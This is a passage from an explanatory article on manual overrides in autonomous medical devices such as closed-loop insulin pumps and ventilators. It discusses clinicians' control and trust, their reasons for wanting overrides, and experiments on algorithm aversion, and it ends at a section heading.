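# Manual override in autonomous medical devices: clinicians' control, trust and patient safety

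## What is a manual override in an autonomous medical device?

An autonomous medical device chooses and delivers changes in treatment without a person approving each one. Examples include an insulin pump that raises its own rate when a sensor shows high blood sugar and a ventilator that turns up the oxygen when a patient's blood carries too little. A manual override is any action by which a clinician stops, replaces or changes what such a device is doing to the patient. Typing in a new target and pressing the stop button are both overrides.

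Clinicians tend to want a manual override. In interviews at an English hospital about a hypothetical pump described in a written scenario, staff suggested that overrides would help them feel in control and avoid confusion. Whether an override gives them actual control and whether it makes patients safer are separate questions, and both are hard to discuss without knowing what the device is doing when someone interrupts it.

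### The closed loop

Most of these devices are closed-loop devices, which measure a body variable, compare it with a target and adjust treatment automatically. Regulators call this physiologic closed-loop control. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides such a device into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, with the patient completing the loop. In an automated insulin system, the sensor measures blood sugar, the algorithm compares the reading with the target and calculates a new infusion rate, and the actuator, a pump, delivers insulin at that rate. The sensor then measures the resulting change in blood sugar, and the cycle repeats.

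The patient is the least predictable part of the system. The same dose can affect two people differently, and a person's response can change as an illness gets worse. Meals, other drugs or a change of position can push the controlled variable off target. Engineers call these disturbances, and a controller mostly corrects for them, since clinicians seldom change the target once the device is running.

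*The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) describes ordinary care as already a loop of this kind: the clinician reads the monitor, compares the numbers with a goal and changes the ventilator. When the clinician leaves, nothing responds to changes in the patient until someone returns. An automatic controller can make these adjustments in the clinician's absence. A simpler ventilator that regulates only its own output can hold the oxygen fraction at exactly the number a doctor chose while the patient's own oxygen level falls.

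One common algorithm adds up three terms. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, write it as

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(t)dt + Kd·de(t)/dt

where e is the gap between measurement and target, u is the output (in their animal tests, the infusion rate), and the three K's are weights that the designers choose. The first term reacts to the size of the gap. The second grows for as long as the gap lasts, so a patient who responds poorly gets more drug. The third reacts to how fast the gap is closing, and eases the dose off early to avoid overshooting. The second term is a good reason to want limits and somebody watching. If blood sugar stays high because the insulin line has come loose, the calculated rate keeps climbing, and a nurse who reconnects the line may release far more insulin than the patient needs.

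### One pump at three levels of automation

The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project on hypothetical infusion pumps in intensive care. The project focused more on the clinical system around the pump than on the pump itself. Its test case is a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes and sepsis following pneumonia who needs intravenous insulin.

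*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) uses the manual version, which is current practice, as its baseline. The nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, enters the programme and the limits, loads the syringe and presses start. The nurse then reviews the blood sugar results regularly and changes the rate when the protocol requires it.

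In the automated version, checks are done by barcode, and the pump programmes itself, selects its limits and starts without a final human confirmation. The user can override soft limits after a warning but cannot override hard limits. The pump alerts the nurse only if something in the records, such as steroid treatment or known insulin resistance, makes the standard protocol likely to fail. Despite this automation, the pump is not yet a closed-loop system, because it has no continuous blood sugar signal in this scenario.

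In the autonomous version of this scenario, a sampling device in a central vein measures blood sugar continuously. The pump picks the best-fitting protocol, changes the rate in response to the readings, and gradually develops a protocol for the individual patient, including changes made before they are needed. It does all this within preset limits.

People often use numbered scales to describe how autonomous a device is. *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) adapts the six-level scale for self-driving cars, placing the smart pumps of that time at level 2 and the autonomous pump at level 5. Surgeons also have a six-level scale, but the same level can mean something different on it. A level 2 pump checks that it has the right drug and the right patient, while a level 2 surgical robot carries out part of an operation.

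*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022) describes a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, that separates four functions a person or machine can perform: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring the result. With the manual pump, the nurse does nearly all of this, and the machine only pushes the syringe at the rate it has been given. The autonomous pump performs the first three functions, and the nurse monitors. Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, a tutorial on implanted and wearable nerve stimulators, describe this as a shift from a human "in the loop", who makes every change, to a human "on the loop", who sets the target, the limits and the basic rules and then supervises. In an override, the supervisor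 takes back some of the selecting or executing.

### Kinds of override

How much the clinician takes back varies a lot. The table runs from the weakest override to the strongest, using the autonomous insulin pump.

| Override | What the clinician does | What the pump goes on doing |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the target | Enters a higher or lower blood sugar goal | Measures, calculates and infuses as before, toward the new goal |
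| Changing the limits | Raises or lowers the maximum rate | Measures, calculates and infuses as before, inside the new boundary |
| Adding or withholding a dose | Gives extra insulin, or blocks one increase | Keeps adjusting the rate around the clinician's action |
| Pausing | Suspends delivery for a while | Keeps measuring, delivers nothing, and resumes on a timer or a command |
| Switching to manual | Sets the rate by hand | Infuses at that rate and may still display readings, but no longer chooses |
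| Emergency stop | Halts delivery at once | Delivers nothing, though the sensor may stay on |

An override is stronger in this sense when it leaves less of the loop automatic. Strength doesn't measure the effect on the patient, since a large change of target can reduce insulin delivery more than a short pause would. Not every device offers every user the whole range of overrides. Patients with the nerve stimulators that Marks and colleagues describe may be able to switch programmes, fine-tune the intensity or trigger an emergency stop, while clinicians set the rules.

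Some of these actions are less direct than they appear. A new upper limit has no effect until the pump reaches it. A hospital educator in the SAM interviews described a case where it would matter, in which the regime allows up to four millilitres an hour, the pump is already at four, and the patient's blood sugar is still 25 millimoles per litre. The healthy range is about 4 to 6, according to Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues (2019), in *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems*. Whoever changes the limit is deciding whether the pump should go to six, eight or twelve millilitres an hour.

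If the nurse injects an extra dose of insulin from a separate syringe while the loop is running, blood sugar falls and the pump cuts its own rate in response, which may cancel part of what the nurse intended. The pump is working as designed, because a feedback controller treats an unannounced dose like any other disturbance. The FDA guidance suggests that designers consider capping the total amount delivered, including drug that the body has not yet responded to. A dose from another syringe is not included in that total unless somebody enters it.

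Even an emergency stop can't remove a drug the patient has already received, and the lag between dose and effect depends on the drug. In *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) give lags for two drugs that raise blood pressure: one to three minutes for an injection of phenylephrine, and three to five minutes for a change in a norepinephrine infusion. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a patient in shock may depend on the infusion. For similar reasons, a device that detects a fault, such as a disconnected sensor, may keep infusing at a fixed rate instead of shutting off. This is a fallback mode rather than an override, because no clinician started it.

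### Overriding a treatment and overriding an alert

Hospital staff also say "override" when a doctor clicks past a drug-interaction warning or declines a dose that a program recommends. This is an alert override, and evidence about it applies only indirectly to taking over a treatment in progress.

Advisory software and autonomous devices differ most in what happens when the clinician does nothing. A recommendation that a doctor ignores has no effect on the patient, but an autonomous pump keeps adjusting the insulin even if the nurse ignores it. So a study showing that clinicians dismiss most advice would not show that they often intervene in automatic treatment. It could even mislead, because clinicians who weren't paying attention would be counted as dismissing the advice, though the same inattention would let automatic treatment continue.

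An alert also prompts the clinician to respond, whereas nothing may signal the need to take over a treatment. FDA warns that a closed-loop device can hold a variable steady through ever larger changes in therapy, so that the monitor never alarms while the patient deteriorates. For example, a septic patient's blood sugar may stay normal while the insulin rate doubles overnight, and that rate is the only clue that something is wrong. A nurse who notices it can't just dismiss the pump's dosing like a warning, but must quickly replace it with another treatment.

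Some things probably carry over, and attention is the most likely. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that an intensive-care professional can hear more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. Someone who has learned to silence alarms may well also silence an alarm from a pump that needs human intervention.

Some cases are hard to classify. Some blood-pressure systems propose each change and wait for a clinician to confirm it. Refusing leaves the treatment unchanged, so it belongs with declined recommendations. A user who passes a soft limit on a pump dismisses a warning and changes the dose with the same keystroke, so this action fits both categories. In an example from the SAM project, the autonomous system requires an electronic medication order, but the nurse has only a doctor's spoken one, and a "manual override" lets the infusion go ahead. This override gives the device control by waiving a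 condition for starting, whereas every override in the table takes some control away from the device.

### Control, trust, and the feeling of control

A sense of control is a person's feeling that they can determine what happens. Real control is the power to do so. During treatment, it depends on a sequence: the clinician has to notice the problem, decide, reach the device and act, and the patient's body has to respond before harm occurs. An override button gives the clinician real control only if there is time for all of these steps. A chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's (RAPS) *Artificial Intelligence* also bases its classification on whether a person can intervene in time. Under direct control, the device waits for a person before continuing. Under supervisory control, it acts alone, but a person can step in. Under no control, a person "cannot intervene in a timely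 fashion". The chapter calls only devices in this last class "autonomous", which is narrower than common usage.

Suppose the pump's sensor drifts and reads too high. The pump gives more insulin, and the screen shows blood sugar falling to target. The nurse has practised with the stop button, knows that it works and feels in charge. The button does work throughout, but the nurse sees no reason to press it until the patient starts sweating, and by then the surplus insulin is already in the blood.

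Trust is the willingness to rely on the device. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the device is in the situation at hand. In another of the SAM examples, the pump has previously managed septic patients well, but this patient needs tighter blood sugar control than usual and the pump does not detect this. A nurse who judges the pump by its record will trust it too much, even though the record is accurate.

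A nurse can also make the opposite error. The autonomous pump makes some changes ahead of need, so it may raise the insulin before blood sugar goes up. A nurse who works from the latest reading and a printed protocol may take this for a mistake and switch to manual, thinking this is good care. If the pump's change was correct, the switch leaves the patient's blood sugar less well controlled. The nurse has control of the pump and feels in control, but uses that control badly. A clinician can feel in control, have the power to intervene or trust the device to the right degree without either of the others, so an interview or questionnaire that captures the feeling is poor evidence about the rest.

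### Devices in use and on trial

Insulin delivery is the most familiar case outside the hospital. The "artificial pancreas" connects a continuous glucose monitor to an insulin pump, and the US regulator has approved a version that *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (2022) describes as semi-automated. Patients often operate the device themselves, so the person overriding it may have no clinical training.

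In ventilation, oxygen control is the most advanced form of automation. Von Platen and colleagues report that by 2020 three controllers that adjust the oxygen supply of newborns were on the market, while automatic control of carbon dioxide was still at the proof-of-concept stage. The oxygen controllers automate one setting, and the clinician chooses the target. Automated anaesthesia devices work in a similar way. The FDA guidance lists machines that adjust the anaesthetic gas according to the patient's exhaled breath, and systems that adjust infusions according to the brain's electrical activity.

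Blood-pressure control remains closer to research. Closed-loop systems have been used in obstetric anaesthesia, major surgery and, to a limited extent, intensive care. Felippe and colleagues judge human supervision essential for every current platform. One system that managed four drugs at once during heart surgery needed continuous oversight. The controller that Sriram and colleagues reported in October 2026 has so far been tested only in simulations, on a bench and in anaesthetised pigs.

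Most surgical robots are not autonomous. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, graded the systems that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023, and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) puts 86% of cleared robots at level 1, where the surgeon makes every movement, and 6% at level 3, where the robot performs a task under supervision. At level 1 there is little to override, because the instrument moves only when the surgeon does. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) places laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling as high as level 4, since the machine cuts by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. That grading is debatable, because these machines carry out a programmed sequence under supervision and don't choose new treatment as the insulin pump does. The obvious override is therefore to stop them. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues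 draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the agency plans a two-day public workshop on evaluating robots with autonomous or remote capabilities.

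## Why do clinicians want to be able to override?

Clinicians give several reasons for wanting an override, but most who have discussed it with researchers had never used the devices in question. The English hospital staff, for example, were interviewed about the hypothetical insulin pump.

Sujan and colleagues held those interviews with 26 people between May and November 2019, for 20 to 45 minutes each. Four had been intensive-care patients, 13 worked at the hospital (including a business manager), five developed technology and four worked in regulation or standards. The clinicians described themselves as autonomous practitioners. An intensive-care nurse often spends a whole shift with one patient, feels responsible for that patient and wants to control the treatment, so a pump that adjusts itself could make the nurse anxious. Participants suggested that manual overrides could contribute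 to a feeling of control and avoid confusion and complications in care.

That suggestion appears in only one sentence of the published results. Sujan and colleagues don't support it with a quotation or say how many people made it, and their interview guide had no heading on overrides. The pump was imaginary, so nobody used an override or measured its effect on control, confusion or complications. The staff are good authorities on what would make them feel in control, but they could only predict whether an override would prevent confusion on a ward, because they had no more experience of such a pump than anyone else.

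Participants also asked for alerts and feedback so they would know what the pump was doing and whether it was checking the same things they would. An override is of little use without that information.

### Later studies

*Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups held between April and June 2026 with 38 intensive-care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals. The nurses found AI advice useful only if they could question, verify, delay or override it. Thirty-five of them said they never or rarely used AI for problems in their unit, so the discussion again relied on imagined cases. One of the five scenarios featured a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation, which would prompt almost anyone to talk about checking.

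Some of the nurses wanted more than an override. One said a robot should ask first, so that the nurse could answer "Do it" or "Do not do it". Another would not let a robot give medication for now, and later perhaps only under supervision. A pump that needs approval for every change is not autonomous, so these nurses were rejecting autonomy. Sengul and colleagues call the nurses' views anticipatory.

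In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency medicine, at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025. They also interviewed 11 people, using mock alerts. The software only advises, so this is indirect evidence about autonomous devices. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding how an AI system reaches its output increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI gives reliable insights. A nurse practitioner said of any supportive tool that "you should be able to override the tool's recommendation".

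Trust also depended on the patient. Three quarters of respondents would trust AI with a stable patient on a ward, but 44% would trust it with a critically ill one, the kind of patient many autonomous devices are meant for. But five of the interviewees, all doctors or advanced practitioners, also worked through a case of septic shock. They were sceptical of AI for the first fluids and a simple choice of antibiotic, and more open to it for choosing blood-pressure drugs and managing fluids later on, often on condition that they trusted the data. Five interviews can't outweigh the survey, which was itself small, but clinicians may resent a machine most where a protocol already tells them what to do and welcome it where they are unsure.

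In *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems*, Farrington, Murphy and Hovorka (2020) interviewed 36 clinicians at five English diabetes clinics about closed-loop insulin systems. Ten of the clinicians had been closely involved in trials of these systems. The interviews took place between October 2017 and June 2018, when England had no national guidance on who should get one. The clinicians worried about surrendering control to an algorithm, about overly cautious algorithms that the user can't modify, and about deskilling. The hospital staff had similar worries about the imaginary pump, but these clinicians were worried on their patients' behalf. A nurse described people who had managed their own blood sugar closely for years and would now have to step back. A physician feared that if the system failed, families would no longer know what to do.

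*Who Should Access Closed-Loop Technology* (Farrington, Hovorka and Murphy, 2020), a second paper from the same interviews, quotes a physician who expected some patients to refuse to hand control to "an inanimate object". Other clinicians feared that patients would plug the system in and forget about it. The clinicians recognised in some patients the same wish for control that hospital staff express about themselves, but they were talking about patients, so the interviews are poor evidence that clinicians want an override for their own use.

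Clinicians have roughly six kinds of reasons for wanting to step in, and only some depend on the device having faults. It helps to ask whether each reason would still apply if the device were better.

### What the device can't see

A nurse in the interviews about the imaginary pump said that treatment "isn't just numbers", and that sometimes one look at a patient is enough to know the day will end badly. A nurse in Istanbul made a similar point about a patient's face, colour and behaviour.

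A pump lacks some ordinary data that clinicians use. A hospital educator listed things that upset blood sugar in a patient with sepsis: steroids, adrenaline, starting or stopping a feed, and whether the other drugs are mixed in dextrose (a sugar) or saline. Hospitals record most of this, so a pump with access to the drug chart and the feeding record could allow for it. That would remove much of this reason for wanting an override, though working out how all these things interact would be hard.

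Extra sensors might pick up some of what a nurse notices in the look of a patient, such as restlessness or a change of colour, but the nurse was describing a judgement that she could not break down into parts. None of these researchers checked how often such hunches are right. People probably remember the ones that came true better than the ones that didn't, and overriding the device on a bad hunch makes treatment worse. But if nurses sometimes see something real that the sensors miss, there is a case for letting them act on it.

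### Failing pumps and bad readings

Hospital staff told Sujan and colleagues that the pumps they already used sometimes failed, and that they didn't expect AI-based pumps to be perfect either. A nurse in Istanbul said that the numbers on the monitor may be wrong and that she would check them before acting. An emergency physician at Emory said there was "a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs".

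Engineers also accept this reason. Sriram and colleagues, writing about automatic blood-pressure control, expect staff to override when the system loses power, warns of a failed component, or misses its target. The last case is difficult because the cause may be a technical fault or the patient's illness. If the controller is working but the patient isn't responding to the drug, a clinician who takes over may do no better by hand.

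Better engineering weakens this reason but doesn't remove it. A second sensor would catch some false readings, and a backup battery would cover a power cut. But with fewer failures, clinicians would also get less practice in dealing with them. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2025), in *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, call this the "out of the loop" problem, in which people who only supervise a machine become worse at detecting its errors and reacting to them. Some of the English hospital staff said they had seen colleagues' skills decline after earlier systems arrived. Researchers would have to measure whether such losses are real and how large they are, but if the staff are right, nurses would need to override a more reliable pump less often and would be less able to do so.

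### Answering for the patient

One nurse imagined the inquest after a patient died because a pump had stopped delivering noradrenaline, a drug that keeps blood pressure up. She didn't think it would be good enough to say that the pump hadn't alerted her, because "it's still my patient". Nurses in Istanbul reasoned similarly. One said that if they followed an AI recommendation without questioning it and the patient came to harm, the fault would be theirs, since they couldn't blame the AI. A technology developer in the English interviews also thought that clinicians would bear responsibility almost by default unless they could prove otherwise.

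One reason clinicians want to be able to override a device is that they expect to be held responsible if it harms a patient. A better device might harm fewer patients, but clinicians would still expect to answer for the harm it did cause. Making someone else responsible would remove this reason for wanting an override.

For *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) interviewed 61 intensive-care clinicians and surveyed 19 data scientists about six tasks, from monitoring to prescribing. They conclude that clinicians who carry full accountability need systems they can interpret, predict and control. If a system doesn't meet those conditions and is less reliable than a person, they advise hospitals either not to use it for the task or to move accountability away from the clinician. If it is at least as reliable as a person, they suggest considering full automation.

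So the nurse's argument supports an override only if she remains responsible for the patient. It could equally support relieving her of blame. An override might even expose her to more blame, because an investigator could ask why she hadn't used it, although how the law divides responsibility is a separate matter.

### Professional identity

The clinicians who called themselves autonomous practitioners were describing their job, regardless of their opinion of the pump. Bienefeld and colleagues looked at this more closely in 2025. One of them observed 30 morning shifts in six intensive-care units, where about 559 nurses and physicians worked, and interviewed 12 senior staff. A head nurse compared guidelines to crash barriers, which protect people but mustn't be too narrow, because every patient is different and staff sometimes need to improvise. The nurse also said that having to solve a problem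 alone when the technology goes wrong is part of what makes the work interesting.

This reason applies even if the device never makes a mistake. A pump that always chose the right dose would leave the nurse less to decide than a mediocre one, so clinicians could object more strongly as devices improve. A sceptic could fairly reply that an override kept for this purpose serves the clinician and not the patient. Bienefeld and colleagues would answer that having autonomy reduces clinicians' stress and keeps them in the job, and that patients suffer when units are short of staff. This is plausible, but their study compared present work with a forecast of work with AI, so it could not show that an override keeps anybody from leaving.

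A machine's effect on autonomy also depends on the clinician's role. Nurses need a physician's approval for many of their actions, so a machine could give some of them more independence. A head of nursing education told Bienefeld and colleagues that it would be great if nurses at the bedside could check with an AI and act without waiting for a doctor.

Profession seems to influence views of surgical robots too. In *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (2026), a set of exploratory interviews about an imagined robot for gynaecological procedures, a gynaecologist wanted physician supervision to "always remain active", while an engineer pointed to safety algorithms and real-time feedback. The gynaecologist may know more about complications or may be defending a role, and these explanations are hard to separate in an interview.

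### Handling the pump as a way of watching

One nurse said an automatic pump would save her only seconds, because she checked her pumps while assessing the patient. She said going to the pump also gave her a chance to look at the patient and talk to them, and let the family see her doing something.

A better pump makes this problem worse because it needs attention less often and so prompts fewer visits. An override doesn't solve the problem, because being able to intervene doesn't prompt the nurse to go to the bedside. A rule that someone examines the patient every hour would probably do more. The problem is a reason to be careful about automation, but a weak reason to include an override.

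Other clinicians see the same change as a benefit. The clinicians and data scientists in Bienefeld and colleagues' 2024 study preferred full automation for only one of the six tasks, monitoring. In a later paper, the same researchers list as an advantage that nurses could leave the bedside for a while without missing critical events. Both views could be right, depending on what nurses do with the time. All four patients in the English interviews said they valued nurses' company, but a short-staffed hospital may well send a nurse with free minutes to another bed.

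### Alert fatigue and strain

People tend to give interviewers reasons that reflect well on them, but a survey can pick up other reasons. For *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026), Clej, Fizedean and colleagues surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. The hospital was introducing software that displayed risk scores, reordered task lists and issued reminders. The nurses read short scenarios and rated how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify the AI's recommendations.

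Alert fatigue, the numbness that comes from too many prompts, had the strongest association with nurses' intention to override (standardised coefficient 0.32). A nurse one standard deviation higher in alert fatigue scored about a third of a standard deviation higher in override intention, with the other factors held equal. Moral distress, the strain of knowing what is right and feeling unable to do it, was second at 0.24. Nurses who felt less able to speak up in their team also had a stronger intention to override. Age, sex and education made no significant difference once the model included these pressures. The model explained 34% of the variation in override intention.

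On a scale from 8 to 40, average override intention rose from 9.4 among the least fatigued nurses to 18.9 among the most fatigued. The higher average is still below the scale's midpoint of 24, so even the most fatigued nurses did not, on average, plan to reject everything.

Part of the main result may come from overlap between the questionnaires. The alert-fatigue scale included a statement about dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them, and the override scale asked nurses whether they would dismiss an alert. Someone who says yes to one is likely to say yes to the other. Clej and colleagues also measured everything at one time point, so they can't say whether fatigue leads to overriding, and they had no records of what nurses actually did. Fewer than one in five of the nurses had received any formal training on the tools.

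This evidence suggests that a wish to override can come from clinicians' working conditions as much as from their judgement about the patient. But it is again about alert overrides, so it doesn't show that a tired nurse would take over an insulin infusion. Working conditions may be the easiest of these reasons to address, since a hospital could start by cutting unnecessary alerts.

### Clinicians who aren't worried

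Some clinicians want physicians to keep making the decisions even though they don't expect AI to reduce their autonomy. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser (2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2024 with seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI system that recommends antibiotics for sepsis. Most expected no loss of clinical autonomy, but all seven thought that AI should not replace physicians as decision-makers, and some gave legal accountability as the reason.

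These answers are consistent, because software that only advises leaves the decision with the doctor. The physicians were counting on that, and an autonomous pump would change it, so they may not be as calm about one. The study was also a trial run of an interview guide, with some conversations lasting only 14 minutes, and Grosser treats the findings as preliminary.

Evidence from staff who work with an autonomous device is more informative. Wilinska, Bachman and colleagues (2023), in *Routine use of automated FiO2 control in Poland*, surveyed 20 newborn units where ventilators adjust the oxygen automatically. Sixteen units said staff had adopted the system quickly. Three reported some resistance and rarely used it. None of the five units that answered a longer survey gave clinicians' dislike of automatic control as a reason for not using it more, and all five said it reduced nurses' workload.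 A later meta-analysis, *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients* (2024), also found that such systems may reduce workload.

In Poland, four of the five units reported that staff tended to rely on the system too much and ignore its alarms, which is closer to the opposite of what the interviews about imaginary devices would suggest. The task may explain part of this. Adjusting a newborn's oxygen by hand is constant work and, according to Wilinska and colleagues, keeps infants in the intended range only about half the time, so nurses may have been glad to give it up. They may also have given up less control than the nurse with the insulin pump, since doctors still chose the target. By anecdotal accounts, though, some nurses were comfortable with frequent alarms because they used the sound to monitor how stable the infant was.

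The Polish staff may still have wanted an override, but the published survey questions don't cover this. The wish may fade as people get used to a device, or the units where staff felt it most strongly may have left the device switched off. The answers probably also reflect the views of nursing and medical supervisors, and a nurse who disliked the system may not have told them.

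## Does an available override increase trust and the sense of control?

People are more willing to use an automated system, sometimes much more, when they can change what it does. It is less clear whether they also trust it more. The best evidence comes from students and people recruited online who were making forecasts, a very different situation from a nurse supervising a pump.

Researchers have measured whether people choose to use a system, how much they say they trust it, and how much they feel they cause what happens. These measures don't always go together, since someone may use a system they distrust because the alternative is worse.

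### Forecasting with an adjustable model

The best-known experiments are in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018). Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on a statistical model once they know it makes mistakes, even if they make bigger ones themselves. The researchers suspected that people disliked being unable to step in when they thought the model was wrong.

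In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to estimate how the student had ranked on a maths test, on a scale of 1 to 100. They could use their own estimates or those of a model built from data on thousands of students. The researchers told them truthfully that the model was off by 17.5 points on average, and paid them up to $5 for accuracy.

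Participants in three groups chose before they started whether to use the model's estimates, and those who declined never saw them. In the first group, participants who used the model could not change its estimates. In the second, they could adjust every estimate by up to 10 points, and in the third, they could change 10 of the 20 estimates by any amount. A fourth group did not have to make this choice and could use the estimates however they liked after seeing them.

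The second study used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The third used the maths test again and varied how large a change people could make.

| Task and participants | Permitted change | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths test, 288 people in a laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 points on every estimate | 76% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 estimates | 73% |
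| Airline passengers, 1,040 people online | None | 47% |
| | Up to 5 ranks on every estimate | 75% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 estimates | 77% |
| Maths test, 816 people online | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 points on every estimate | 71% |
| | Up to 5 points on every estimate | 71% |
| | Up to 2 points on every estimate | 68% |

The third study matters most for medical devices. Cutting the permitted change from 10 points to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. The model was off by 17.5 points on average, so someone who moved every estimate 2 points in the right direction would still be off by at least 15.5 on average. People didn't use their full allowance, and those allowed 2 points moved the estimates by 1.33 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues caution that people may be slightly sensitive to the size of the limit, and they tested nothing smaller than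 2 points.

In most comparisons, people who could adjust the model also forecast more accurately, mainly because more of them used it. The exception was the group in the airline study that could change ten estimates by any amount. They did no better than people who couldn't change any, partly because some of their changes were large and wrong.

People were more likely to use a model they could adjust, but they did not clearly trust it more. In the first three studies, their ratings of confidence in the model did not differ notably between the groups.

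A fourth study comes closer to measuring trust. Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to make ten forecasts by using a model alone, adjusting its forecasts by up to 10 points, or using it freely. People who could make changes were more satisfied with the process, but they weren't significantly more confident that it had performed well. After everyone learned their results, only the people who had to use the model alone became significantly less satisfied and less confident, although their forecasts had been, if anything, slightly better. When participants chose a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to make changes left everything to the model, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

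The chance to adjust seems to have kept disappointing results from lowering people's opinion of the process. That helped here because the model was more accurate than most of the participants. But calibrated trust should fall when a device performs badly, and the participants never used a model that they should have abandoned. If a pump's sensor has drifted, a nurse who still trusts the pump after a run of odd results puts the patient at risk.

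### Replications

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in a preregistered study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, with 280 people recruited online. Participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, and learned that the model was off by 80 bicycles on average. When they had to use its predictions unchanged, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles. The difference of about 23 percentage points is close to what the original researchers found online.

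Bohlen and colleagues also showed about half of the participants graphs of how each factor affected the predictions. Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, against 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to detect a slight benefit. The English hospital staff had asked for feedback on what their imaginary pump was doing. A few graphs shown once before the task are a weak version of that, and a live display on a pump might have more effect.

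Sixty-eight of the 280 participants outperformed the model, and all but one of them had access to its predictions. The best argument for an override is that a person may see a machine's answer and improve on it, but about three quarters of the participants did not.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, only partly replicated the effect. They also found that letting people choose the type of algorithm reduced their aversion, but letting them choose which factors it used did not. Combining a say in how the model was built with the right to adjust its output worked no better than either alone. If these results carry over to hospitals, letting staff choose the protocol a pump follows might reassure them about as much as letting them change the rate.

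In Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), 292 people chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate fellow participant. Being able to adjust the recommendation raised the preference for the algorithm by only 7 percentage points. This may be because people liked the algorithm anyway, choosing it 66% of the time. It may also be because turning it down meant relying on a stranger, whereas in the earlier experiments it meant relying on oneself. The choice facing a nurse who could run the infusion by hand is closer to the one in the earlier experiments.

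Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022) cite similar findings from studies of driving, in which people trusted automated vehicles more if they could overrule them, even if they never did. Their paper, *EMMI*, describes a project and has no results of its own. The project aims to give passengers back a feeling of control through indirect steering, partly because the team thinks taking over directly is mentally demanding and could be unsafe.

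### An override that reassures without giving power

If being able to adjust a forecast by two points is enough to make people accept it, a manufacturer could make clinicians more willing to use a device without giving them meaningful control over the treatment. For example, an insulin pump might let a nurse raise or lower its rate by only 2%. The forecasting results suggest that the nurse might accept this pump almost as readily as one with a much wider range. But if the sensor reads too high and the pump is giving twice the insulin the patient needs, lowering the rate by 2% won't prevent low blood sugar.

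There is still a serious case for offering such a control. If the device treats patients better than staff can by hand, clinicians who refuse it leave patients worse off, and allowing small adjustments may be the least harmful way to change their minds. A narrow limit also restricts the damage from bad adjustments. In the second round of the fourth forecasting study, people who relied on their own judgement were off by 24.5 points on average, those who used the model freely by about 20, and those who could adjust it by up to 10 points by about 18. Participants had chosen their own methods, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that it may be worth accepting slightly worse forecasts from the model if people then make smaller errors overall.

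Offering a limited override doesn't require deceiving anyone. Participants in the forecasting experiments knew how far they could move the model's estimates, and had to type out a sentence stating the limit. Many still found the model more acceptable when they could move its estimates by up to two points. A hospital could be just as open about what a control does.

The objection is that people can know the limit of a control without knowing which problems it can't fix. A forecaster who can adjust a bad estimate by only two points loses a few cents, and no one is in danger. But a ward nurse who feels able to intervene may delay calling for help, and the hospital may count that nurse as a safeguard when deciding whether the device is safe enough to use.

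People with a real power to correct an algorithm may not use it when it is most needed. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate. Letting them adjust recommendations increased their use of the algorithm but made the final decisions less accurate. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgements. Both experiments are about advice, so they are indirect evidence about treatment devices, but they suggest that having a person in charge of the final decision can be reassuring without providing much protection.

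A token adjustment seems defensible on a device that has already proved better than manual care and has other protection against failure, such as a working stop button. The adjustment can't provide that protection itself, so staff acceptance of a device with an override shouldn't count as evidence that the override would help in an emergency.

### The feeling of causing what happens

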